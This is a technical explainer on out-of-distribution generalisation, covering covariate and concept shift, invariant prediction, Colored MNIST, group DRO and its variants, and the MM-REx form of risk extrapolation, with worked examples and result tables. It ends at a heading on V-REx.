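# Risk extrapolation (REx) and distributionally robust training: keeping models reliable when the environment shifts

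## Environments, risks and the ways data can shift

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, also called domain generalisation, is the problem of training a machine-learning model that keeps working when the data in use differ from the training data. Standard learning theory gives no guarantee here, because it assumes that training and test examples come from one distribution. Several methods try to solve this problem by training on data from several sources and using the differences between them as a guide to what may change later. One such method, risk extrapolation (REx), pushes a model towards equal error on every source. Krueger and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*.

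The usual example is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For cows in an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For one picture taken by the sea, its top five labels included no animal, and for another the closest label was "mammal". The familiar explanation, that the model had learned to rely on grass, comes from later papers. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a thought experiment in which most training pictures of cows show green fields and most pictures of camels show desert, so a classifier can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal.

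Beery and colleagues also measured the effect, using motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten camera locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new locations. Error rose from 19.06% at the familiar locations to 41.04% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal lowered these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but error was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Background therefore probably doesn't explain all of the increase, since lighting and camera angle also vary between locations.

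Much larger models have the same weakness. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 picture questions in which a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, points to a wrong answer. All 15 vision-language models they tested, including o3 and GPT-4o, scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, but 64–85% on ordinary questions. Selection explains part of that gap, because the questions were drawn from GPT-4o's mistakes. But o4-mini, which was not used in the selection, scored 51% on new synthetic images with the same cues, compared with 82% on ordinary questions. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, but *SPELUNKA* (2026) still lists such errors as a current problem for vision-language models.

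### Environments and risk

An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own distribution P_e(X, Y) over inputs X and targets Y, where e indexes the m training environments. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with varied environments, including five hospitals for tumour detection, 323 cameras for wildlife, and 2,586 reviewers for product-review sentiment.

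The division into environments must be informative. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't show what varies, and that splitting the data on an arbitrary variable can create misleading correlations.

The risk of a model with parameters θ in environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P_e.

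Here f_θ(X) is the model's prediction and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train, pools the examples from all environments and minimises the average loss. Each environment counts in proportion to its number of examples, and training ignores which environment each example came from.

OOD generalisation has a different target. It asks for the smallest worst-case risk over a perturbation set F, the set of distributions that the model might meet in use:

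R_OOD(θ) = max R_e(θ) over all e in F.

In domain generalization, the learner has no data from the test environment, labelled or unlabelled. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses this condition to distinguish the problem from domain adaptation, where unlabelled test inputs are available during training.

### Why the perturbation set carries the assumptions

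No method can do well for every F. If an input never occurs in training, the training data don't constrain its label. So for any predictor, there is a possible environment made up mostly of that input, labeled so that the predictor gets it wrong. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) uses this construction to prove that no algorithm can choose good features for a completely unknown target.

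The difficulty remains even when the list of possible rules is short. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, give the learner a known list of candidate rules, one of them correct, and reveal labelled inputs region by region. They show that with more than two candidates and infinitely many inputs, no fixed amount of training is enough for every order in which the regions might appear. For example, with three yes-or-no rules, at least two must agree on any input, so over infinitely many inputs some pair agrees infinitely often. If those inputs come first, the learner cannot tell the pair apart, however many it sees. The theorem is about exact recovery of the rule, which is stricter than low risk, but Yang and colleagues add that tolerating some error does not by itself help. A guarantee still needs an assumption that links the seen region to the unseen one.

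That assumption enters through the choice of F. If a system will meet the same groups of people as in training but in different proportions, F can contain just the mixtures of the training environments. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) makes this choice by minimising the largest training risk. A new hospital is harder to cover because it may not resemble any mixture of the old ones. Krueger and colleagues assume that the training environments show the directions in which data vary, and that the test environment may lie further out in the same directions. Arjovsky and colleagues make F wider still, allowing nearly any change that leaves intact the process that generates the target.

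### Covariate shift, concept shift and interventions

A joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y given X), and either factor can move.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y given X) stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. The ideal predictor is the same in both settings, but a model with limited data or capacity may fit well only where its training inputs were dense. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a fixed P(Y given X) does not guarantee success, even when a single classifier would do well in both environments.

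Concept shift is a change in P(Y given X). Suppose Y is whether a patient is ill and X is the result of a test that is right for 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy. In a town where 10% of patients are ill, half of those who test positive are ill. In a town where 50% are ill, 90% of those who test positive are ill. The test is equally accurate in both towns, but P(Y given X) differs because the disease causes the result and is more common in the second town.

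The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift is less sharp than the formula suggests. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift is undefined when some inputs occur in only one of the two environments. For example, if no night images occur in training, the training distribution does not define P(Y given X) for them, so it cannot be compared with that of the other environment. They instead pair each input with nearby inputs from the other environment and compare the labels across the pairs.

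Sorting shifts by their cause gives another way to see them. A structural causal model assigns each variable a mechanism, a rule that computes its value from its direct causes and a random noise term. An intervention replaces one or more of these mechanisms and leaves the others alone. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables:

- X1 ← noise with variance σ²
- Y ← X1 + noise with variance σ²
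- X2 ← Y + noise with variance 1

X1 is a cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y. Two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A least-squares regression of Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both inputs puts nearly all its weight on X2, because X2 is a close copy of Y. Its coefficients on X1 and X2 are about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. If an intervention then sets X2 to one million, the two-input regression predicts a value above 900,000 whatever Y is, while the regression on X1 alone works as before.

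Krueger and colleagues call a change that results from interventions on the inputs an interventional shift. It can take either of the earlier forms. A new distribution for X1 changes which inputs occur but not P(Y given X1, X2), so it is a covariate shift. A new mechanism for X2 changes how X2 relates to Y, and so changes P(Y given X1, X2). The mechanism of Y itself must stay the same, at least on average, because arbitrary changes to it would make prediction hopeless.

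Researchers can disagree about which variable is the cause. Arjovsky and colleagues report Bernhard Schölkopf's view that recognising handwritten digits means inferring a cause from its effect, since the digit the writer had in mind produced the pixels. For most labelled image collections, they lean towards treating the image as the cause of the label, because an annotator looks at the picture and then writes the label. This reasoning does not apply to an X-ray paired with a biopsy result, because the label does not come from the image.

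### Invariant representations and invariant predictors

This literature uses two similarly named ideas, invariant representations and invariant predictors. Both concern the features Φ(X) that a model extracts from an input X. An invariant representation is one whose features have the same distribution, P_e(Φ(X)), in every environment e. An invariant predictor uses features for which the conditional distribution of the target, P_e(Y given Φ(X)), is the same in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims for an invariant predictor by seeking features for which one classifier is optimal in every environment.

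Requiring features to have the same distribution in every environment can mislead when class frequencies change. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, half the cases in the source environment are positive and 90% in the target, and nothing else differs. If the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predictions. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore labels half of the target cases positive, so at least 40% of its predictions there are wrong and its accuracy is at most 60%. (The paper gives a cap of 20%, which is an arithmetic slip.) With the original features, a classifier trained on the source would have carried over, because the features of positive cases appear more often in the target but still indicate the same class.

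Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version. When class frequencies differ and the feature distributions match, the source and target errors must total at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two class distributions, which measures their distance on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is loose, giving about 7% for frequencies of 50% and 90%, while direct counting gives 40%.

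Matching feature distributions can also fail when class frequencies are equal across environments. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −1/2, while target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 3/2. The rule "positive between −1/2 and 3/2" classifies both perfectly. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes both fill the interval from 0 to 1. The feature distributions then match exactly, but each point has opposite labels in the two environments, so every classifier's two error rates sum to 1. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with three collections of digit images, accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations of feature matching and then declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving.

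Invariant prediction has limits. In the medical example, the probability of disease given a positive result changed with how common the disease was, so a predictor that uses only the test result is not invariant. An invariant relation can also be useless for prediction. In the three-variable example, a model that ignores its input satisfies the invariance condition, so features need to predict well as well as be stable. A feature is spurious if its relation to the target changes between environments, even if it predicts well in training.

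### Colored MNIST

The test case that recurs most often in work on these methods is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The recipe has four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
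3. Choose one of two colours to match the final label, then switch the colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red or green accordingly.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes a version with 30,000 images in each training environment and 10,000 in the test environment. The accuracy of the two simplest rules follows from how the dataset is constructed.

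| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 10% |

The causal order is shape, then label, then colour, as with X1, Y and X2 above, and the environments differ by an intervention on colour. This intervention changes both P(Y given X) and P(X). P(X) changes because colour agrees with the digit's original class in 65% and 70% of images in the two training environments, but in only 30% of test images.

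The label noise makes the problem hard for ordinary training, because shape would otherwise predict the label perfectly and a model would have little reason to use colour. With the noise, colour is the better predictor in both training environments. When shape and colour disagree in the pooled data, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the best rule for that data is to always follow colour, which gives an accuracy of 85%. A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained by ERM reached 87.4% in training, presumably by also memorising some examples, and 17.1% in the test environment. The same kind of network trained on greyscale copies reached 73.0% in the test environment.

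The only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable is the difference between 80% and 90%, and shuffling the two environments together removes it. Few practical datasets have this structure. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared Colored MNIST with six other image collections and noted that in the other six, the environment mostly changes how the pictures look and has little effect on the correct label for a given picture.

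## Minimising the risk of the worst group

Developers rarely know what mix of cases a deployed model will meet. A classifier trained mostly on data from city hospitals may be used in a rural one, where the mix of patients is different. Advocates of robust optimisation argue that developers should therefore prepare for the worst mixture. If the model's risk is acceptable on the worst distribution in the perturbation set, it is acceptable on all the others. Training this way usually reduces accuracy somewhat on the average training case.

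### Balls around one training distribution

When all the training data come from one distribution p, a common perturbation set is a ball: every distribution q within some distance δ of p. One family of distance measures is the f-divergences,

D_f(q‖p) = E_p[f(q/p)],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training over such a ball amounts to a game. An adversary multiplies the loss of each example by a weight q/p, raising the weights of badly predicted examples and lowering the rest, and the radius δ limits how far the weights can stray from 1. The learner then minimises the reweighted loss.

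For classification, this protects less than it seems to. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proved that if performance means the error rate, ranking classifiers by their worst-case error over the ball gives the same order as ranking them by their training error, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. The adversary can only raise the error by moving weight onto misclassified examples, and how much it can move depends only on what share of the examples are misclassified. If it can at most triple the weight of any example, a classifier with 10% training error has a worst-case error of 30%, and one with 20% has 60%, whichever examples they get wrong.

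In practice, classifiers are trained to minimise a smooth substitute for the error rate. Hu and colleagues showed that, for models with a single output, the robust solution with such a substitute is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers, but the model is still optimised for the training distribution.

Some f-divergence balls also exclude every distribution that gives any probability to an outcome absent from p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, puts such distributions infinitely far away. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) cites this drawback in arguing for the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other, so a dataset of slightly altered images counts as close to the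 original. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes of a Wasserstein ball's radius. A ball of radius 0 contains only the training distribution and gives ordinary training. Once the radius reaches the largest distance between any two possible outcomes, the ball contains every distribution concentrated on a single outcome, so training guards against the worst possible outcome.

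Choosing the radius is difficult. According to Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, very small balls act as a regulariser, limiting how closely the model fits its data, while larger ones can contain implausible distributions and make the model too pessimistic.

### Mixtures of known groups

Sagawa and colleagues instead use prior knowledge of the data to build the perturbation set F. They divide the training examples into m groups and let F contain every mixture of those groups. These mixtures can differ greatly from the training distribution, but only in a few directions. For example, their Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training images in four groups. An adversary that mixes the groups can choose only three weights freely, whereas one that reweights individual images can choose 4,794, which is enough to put all the weight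 on a few mislabelled images.

Groups take the place of environments here, but Sagawa and colleagues define them more finely. Each group combines a label with an attribute that they expect to mislead the model, such as "waterbird on a land background". This definition affects which distributions can be formed by mixing groups. Mixtures of the four bird groups include one in which most waterbirds are on land, the reverse of the training data. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, so any mixture of the two falls between those values, and a model trained with group DRO still relies on colour.

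Risk is an average over examples, so the risk on a mixture is the same mixture of the group risks. For any weights q_g that are non-negative and add to 1,

Σ q_g R_g(θ) ≤ max R_g(θ),

because an average cannot exceed its largest member. Putting all the weight on the worst group attains the bound. With risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, equal weights give 0.6 and no mixture gives more than 1.1. Minimising the worst case over infinitely many mixtures therefore comes down to minimising the largest of m numbers.

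### The group DRO algorithm

One could compute every group's risk at each step and reduce the largest, but this is slow on large datasets. An earlier algorithm that picked the group with the worst average loss at each step was sometimes unstable when Sagawa and colleagues tried it. Their own algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and changes the weights gradually. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw a group g, with the same probability for every group, and then draw an example from it.
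2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on that example and η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add to 1 again.
4. Change the parameters θ by −η_θ q_g ∇ℓ, an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

Suppose a model predicts the same number θ for every input, and its loss is the squared error. The correct answer is 0.5 in group A and 2 in group B. θ starts at 1, both group weights start at 0.5, η_q = 1 and η_θ = 0.1. If the algorithm draws B, the loss is (1 − 2)² = 1, so B's weight becomes 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 1.86, gives 0.73 for B and 0.27 for A. The gradient is 2(1 − 2) = −2, so θ rises by 0.1 × 0.73 × 2 ≈ 0.15, to 1.15. If the algorithm had drawn A, where the loss is 0.25, A's weight would have risen only to 0.56 and θ would have dropped to 0.94.

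With small enough steps, the average of θ over a long run approaches 1.25, where the loss is 0.56 in both groups. If 90% of the training examples come from A, ordinary training instead converges to θ = 0.65, where the loss is 0.02 in A and 1.82 in B.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, such as the one in this example, the error of the averaged parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Even with the extra bookkeeping, running time stayed within 5% of ordinary training.

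A simpler remedy is to fix the weights in advance, for instance by weighting all groups equally. In the example above, this also gives 1.25. Sagawa and colleagues show that for convex losses some fixed weighting always gives the group DRO solution, although finding it generally means solving the group DRO problem first. For non-convex losses there may be no such weighting.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

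Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets, each with a known misleading attribute:

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images.
- CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the misleading attribute. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.
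- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are common in the contradictions. Of 206,175 training pairs, only 1,521 have such a word in a sentence that does follow.

They trained pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, with ERM and with group DRO. They first used standard settings until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, and then tried two kinds of stronger regularisation. The first was a larger ℓ2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small. They raised it from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second was early stopping, which for the image networks meant one pass through the data instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

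| Dataset | Training | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
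| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO performed almost the same as ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI. A network that gets every training example right has almost no loss in any group, so the largest group risk is already close to zero. The networks failed on new examples from the rare groups, which the training loss does not measure. Once regularisation stops the network from fitting every training example, it has to trade off performance between groups, and ERM and group DRO do this differently. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, training accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7% with ERM, compared with 97.5% with group DRO.

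Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement without strong regularisation, but in their own Waterbirds experiment it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% with standard settings. The networks trained with and without group DRO both classified every training image correctly. Krueger and colleagues therefore cite the result as evidence that how the data are weighted can affect what a network learns even when it fits every training example.

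Regularised models still generalise worse on small groups. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant that they tune. This raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA and from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

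A final comparison covered ERM, group DRO and equal group weighting, each tuned over a wider range of settings. Equal weighting came close to group DRO in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and well below group DRO's 77.7%, apparently because it pushed the loss of the rarest group very low at the expense of the others. Much of the benefit on the image datasets therefore comes from balancing the groups, while adapting the weights matters most on MultiNLI.

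### Missing, small and noisy groups

These results depend on group labels for every training example and for the validation data used to choose the settings. The labels do not have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they trained with the original groups and 37.8% for ERM.

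Group DRO does not protect a group that is absent from training, because no mixture of the training groups contains it. *TPO* (2026), which concerns training language models on human preferences, points out that group DRO also holds each group's distribution fixed, so it does not account for new kinds of prompts or changed preferences within a group.

A group with only a few examples is not much better off. Sagawa and colleagues tuned their Waterbirds models on a validation set with each kind of bird equally often on land and water, and they warn that tuning would be harder without it. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested a harsher case in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They cut all but one of their image datasets to 1,000 images, leaving 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group, and used group DRO to correct networks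 that already relied on the misleading feature. Worst-group accuracy rose in eight of nine settings, by between 1.2 and 48.5 points. In the ninth, a smile detector misled by a watermark, worst-group accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. Two validation images per minority group are hardly enough to choose good training settings, so some of this variation is probably luck.

Noise causes a different problem, since the group with the largest risk may simply be the least predictable one. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. One distribution always produces 0.1. The other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The learner has to choose 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate of both means, and its loss is the squared error.

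| Estimate | Risk, constant distribution | Risk, noisy distribution | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest risk selects 0.6, although 0.3 is much better for the constant distribution and barely worse for the noisy one. This happens because at least 0.25 of the risk on the noisy distribution is unavoidable. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the largest regret instead, which selects 0.3. Regret is a model's risk on a distribution minus the lowest risk that any available model achieves on it.

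The concern also applies beyond toy cases. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) warns that, when estimating treatment effects from several sites, minimising the largest risk can overfit to a few noisy sites. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) proves that noise can also lead training over a Wasserstein ball to a solution with needlessly large regret.

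Minimising the largest regret can also fail, as another example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. Suppose one model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and another has risks of 0.51 and 0.4. If a third model achieves zero risk on the first distribution but does badly on the second, the first two models have regrets of 0.5 and 0.51 on the first distribution. Minimising the largest regret then favours the first model because its largest regret is 0.01 lower, despite its far worse result on the second distribution. Group DRO more sensibly chooses the second model. Regret is also hard to estimate for large networks. A network can fit the 56 images of the smallest Waterbirds group perfectly, so the lowest achievable training risk is zero, and subtracting it changes nothing.

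### Inferring the groups from mistakes

Labelling every example by group is expensive, and people may not know which attribute misleads the model. Several methods therefore infer the groups. Most rely on the observation that a network tends to learn easy, misleading features first, so the examples it gets wrong early in training are likely to be those where these features give the wrong answer. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

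It is hard to know when to stop training the first network. If it trains for too long, it memorises the rare examples and no longer misclassifies them. Developers usually choose the stopping point with a validation set that has group labels, so the method still needs some of these labels. In figures compiled in *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), JTT's worst-group accuracy averaged 76.2% over four datasets with such a validation set and 58.9% without one.

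Pezeshki and colleagues' own method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), needs no group labels. It splits the training data randomly into two halves and trains one network on each. Each network also predicts the labels of the half it did not see, which it cannot have memorised. When such a prediction is wrong and confident, XRM often replaces the example's label with it. With two classes, it does so 80% of the time for a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence. The other network then trains on the altered label, and both networks rely increasingly on the misleading feature. At the end, XRM puts every example that either network gets wrong in one environment and the rest in another. Combining the environments with the class labels gives groups for group DRO. XRM chooses its settings by counting altered labels, so it needs no labelled validation set.

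Group DRO with XRM's groups reached an average worst-group accuracy of 80.4% on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments (a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not). It reached 80.5% with human group labels and 67.7% with only class labels as groups. On Colored MNIST, the inferred groups did far better than the original environments (69.7% against 10.1%) because XRM picked out the digits in minority colours.

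Other ways of inferring groups are less dependable. Delzer and Bender grouped images by clustering heatmaps of the regions that a network relied on, but this gave usable group labels in only five of their nine settings. In one setting, tumour detection on slides from two hospitals, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 75.6% with true group labels but 38.6% with inferred ones, which was lower than the uncorrected network's 42.1%.

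If some labelled validation data are available, deep feature reweighting (DFR) is a less demanding option. It trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes it, and refits only the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods by the group labels they use and adds a new one, which infers groups during training and then refits the last layer as DFR does. The table gives some of the paper's worst-group accuracy figures, in per cent.

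| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 | 83.1 |
| JTT | Validation, to choose settings | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 | 79.0 |
| DFR | Validation, to refit the last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 | 83.8 |
| ProME | Validation, to refit the last layer | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
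| Group DRO | Training, and validation to choose settings | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 83.4 |

On these datasets, labelling the whole training set no longer brings a clear advantage. The comparison is loose, since Wang and colleagues took the other methods' figures from earlier papers with different procedures, and ProME's lead comes mostly from CivilComments. Their Waterbirds tests also suggest that most of the improvement comes from refitting the last layer. Removing the penalty that ProME applies across its inferred groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.9% to 73.0% before refitting, but after refitting it was 90.3% with the penalty and 90.7% without it. The choice of refitting data matters more than the penalty. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% after refitting on balanced training data, which had only 56 images in the smallest group, and 92.5% after refitting on held-out validation data.

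Results on other datasets support the same conclusion. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports a method that uses no group labels, yet is competitive with DFR and beats it on MultiNLI. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports 74.5% for the worst group and 78.9% on average for group DRO, a much smaller gap than ERM leaves on the datasets above.

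Inferring groups from mistakes works only if the misleading feature is the one that networks learn first. Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate this with two versions of Colored MNIST. The pooled training data look the same in both, so only the original environment labels, which XRM does not use, distinguish them. In the standard version, XRM with group DRO reaches 71% accuracy in the test environment, against 37% for ERM. In the other, shape becomes misleading while colour stays reliable, and XRM with group DRO reaches 57%, against 85% for ERM.

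## Making the training risks equal: risk extrapolation

Group DRO prepares a model for new mixtures of its training environments. That is not enough in Colored MNIST, where colour is far less reliable in the test environment than in any such mixture. But the reliability of colour also differs between the two training environments. REx uses such differences by assuming that later shifts may go further in the same directions.

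Krueger and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect such shifts. In a space with many dimensions, most of a solid's volume lies close to its surface, so a new point usually falls outside the region enclosed by earlier ones. Hospitals differ in many ways at once, so a sixth hospital is unlikely to be a mixture of the first five. This supports looking beyond mixtures. However, five hospitals differ from one another along at most four directions, and extrapolation gives no protection if the sixth differs along a fifth.

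In Colored MNIST, a model that follows colour has different error rates in the two training environments, and its error keeps rising as colour becomes less reliable, while a model that follows shape has the same error rate however far the colours shift. REx therefore aims both to lower the training risks and to make them more similar. These aims can conflict because lowering the risk in the environment where the model already does best widens the gap, so a REx method will sometimes raise that risk. Equal risk across groups was already one definition of fairness, but REx uses it as a means to better performance in other environments rather than as the goal itself.

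### Letting the weights go negative: MM-REx

Minimax REx (MM-REx) keeps the form of group DRO, a worst case over weighted sums of the training risks, but lets the weights fall below zero:

R_MM-REx(θ) = max Σ λ_e R_e(θ), over all weights with Σ λ_e = 1 and every λ_e ≥ λ_min.

The developer chooses λ_min. To find the maximum, first give each of the m environments the weight λ_min. This uses up mλ_min of the total and leaves 1 − mλ_min to hand out. The worst case puts all of the remainder on the environment with the largest risk, which gives a closed form:

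R_MM-REx(θ) = (1 − mλ_min) max R_e(θ) + λ_min Σ R_e(θ).

At λ_min = 1/m every weight has to be 1/m, and the objective is the mean risk. At λ_min = 0 the second term vanishes, leaving the largest risk, which is group DRO. For negative values the formula is easier to read after rearranging:

R_MM-REx(θ) = max R_e(θ) + |λ_min| Σ (max R_e(θ) − R_e(θ)).

The sum adds up how far each environment's risk is below the highest risk. As λ_min goes to minus infinity, the objective grows without limit unless all these gaps are zero, so only models with exactly equal risks remain candidates. With risks of 0.2 and 0.6 and λ_min = −1, the weights are −1 and 2, and the objective is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. Lowering the smaller risk to 0.1 would worsen the objective to 1.1.

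A negative weight can describe a real environment. As with the mixtures in group DRO, a weighted sum of risks is the risk on the same weighted sum of distributions. In Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label in 20% of images in the first training environment and 10% in the second. Weights of 2 and −1 describe an environment where it disagrees in 2 × 20% − 10% = 30% of images. Weights of 8 and −7 give 90%, as in the test environment. With λ_min = −7, MM-REx therefore guards against the shift to the test environment, although neither training environment resembles it.

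Some weights describe no possible environment. For example, swapping the 8 and the −7 would mean that colour disagrees in −60% of images. Krueger and colleagues call this a quasi-probability distribution, in which the probabilities add up to 1 but some are negative. Where an example has negative probability, a higher loss on it lowers the risk, so mistakes can improve the objective. Negative weights can also make the objective non-convex. The largest of several convex risks is convex, but one convex function minus another may not be, so the convergence proof for group DRO does not carry over automatically. Krueger and colleagues leave open how negative probabilities affect the solutions that training finds.

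### When the mix of inputs changes

Equal risks can also protect against covariate shift if the model lacks the capacity to do well on every input. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with two types of input, COSTLY and CHEAP. The model has to name the type, but it is so limited that it can only answer "COSTLY" with some fixed probability p, whatever the input. Suppose that missing a COSTLY input costs 4, that a false alarm costs 1, and that a share q of the inputs are COSTLY. The risk is then

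R_q(p) = 4q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p.

(The formula in the paper charges for correct answers instead, apparently because of swapped labels.)

Let q be 5% in one training environment and 10% in the other. Ordinary training and group DRO both choose p = 0, so the model never answers "COSTLY", and its risks are 0.2 and 0.4. If half the inputs in a new environment are COSTLY, its risk rises to 2. Only p = 0.8 makes the training risks equal. The risk is then 0.8 for every q, and every other p has a higher worst-case risk.

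This protection doubles one training risk and quadruples the other, and it lowers risk only in environments where more than 20% of inputs are COSTLY. MM-REx gives p = 0.8 once λ_min falls below −2, because weights of 3 and −2 extrapolate to exactly q = 20%. Group DRO would give the same p only if one training environment had q below 20% and the other had q above it.

In another example from the paper, the input X takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The training environments differ in how Y relates to X when X = 2, and in how often X is 0 rather than 1. Extrapolating both differences leads the model to predict 50% for each label when X = 2, and to divide its capacity evenly between the other two values. Ordinary training would fit the average relation at X = 2 and divide capacity according to how often each value occurs. Extrapolation thus handles concept shift and covariate shift together, which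 Krueger and colleagues claim is its main advantage over IRM.

### Penalising the variance: V-REx

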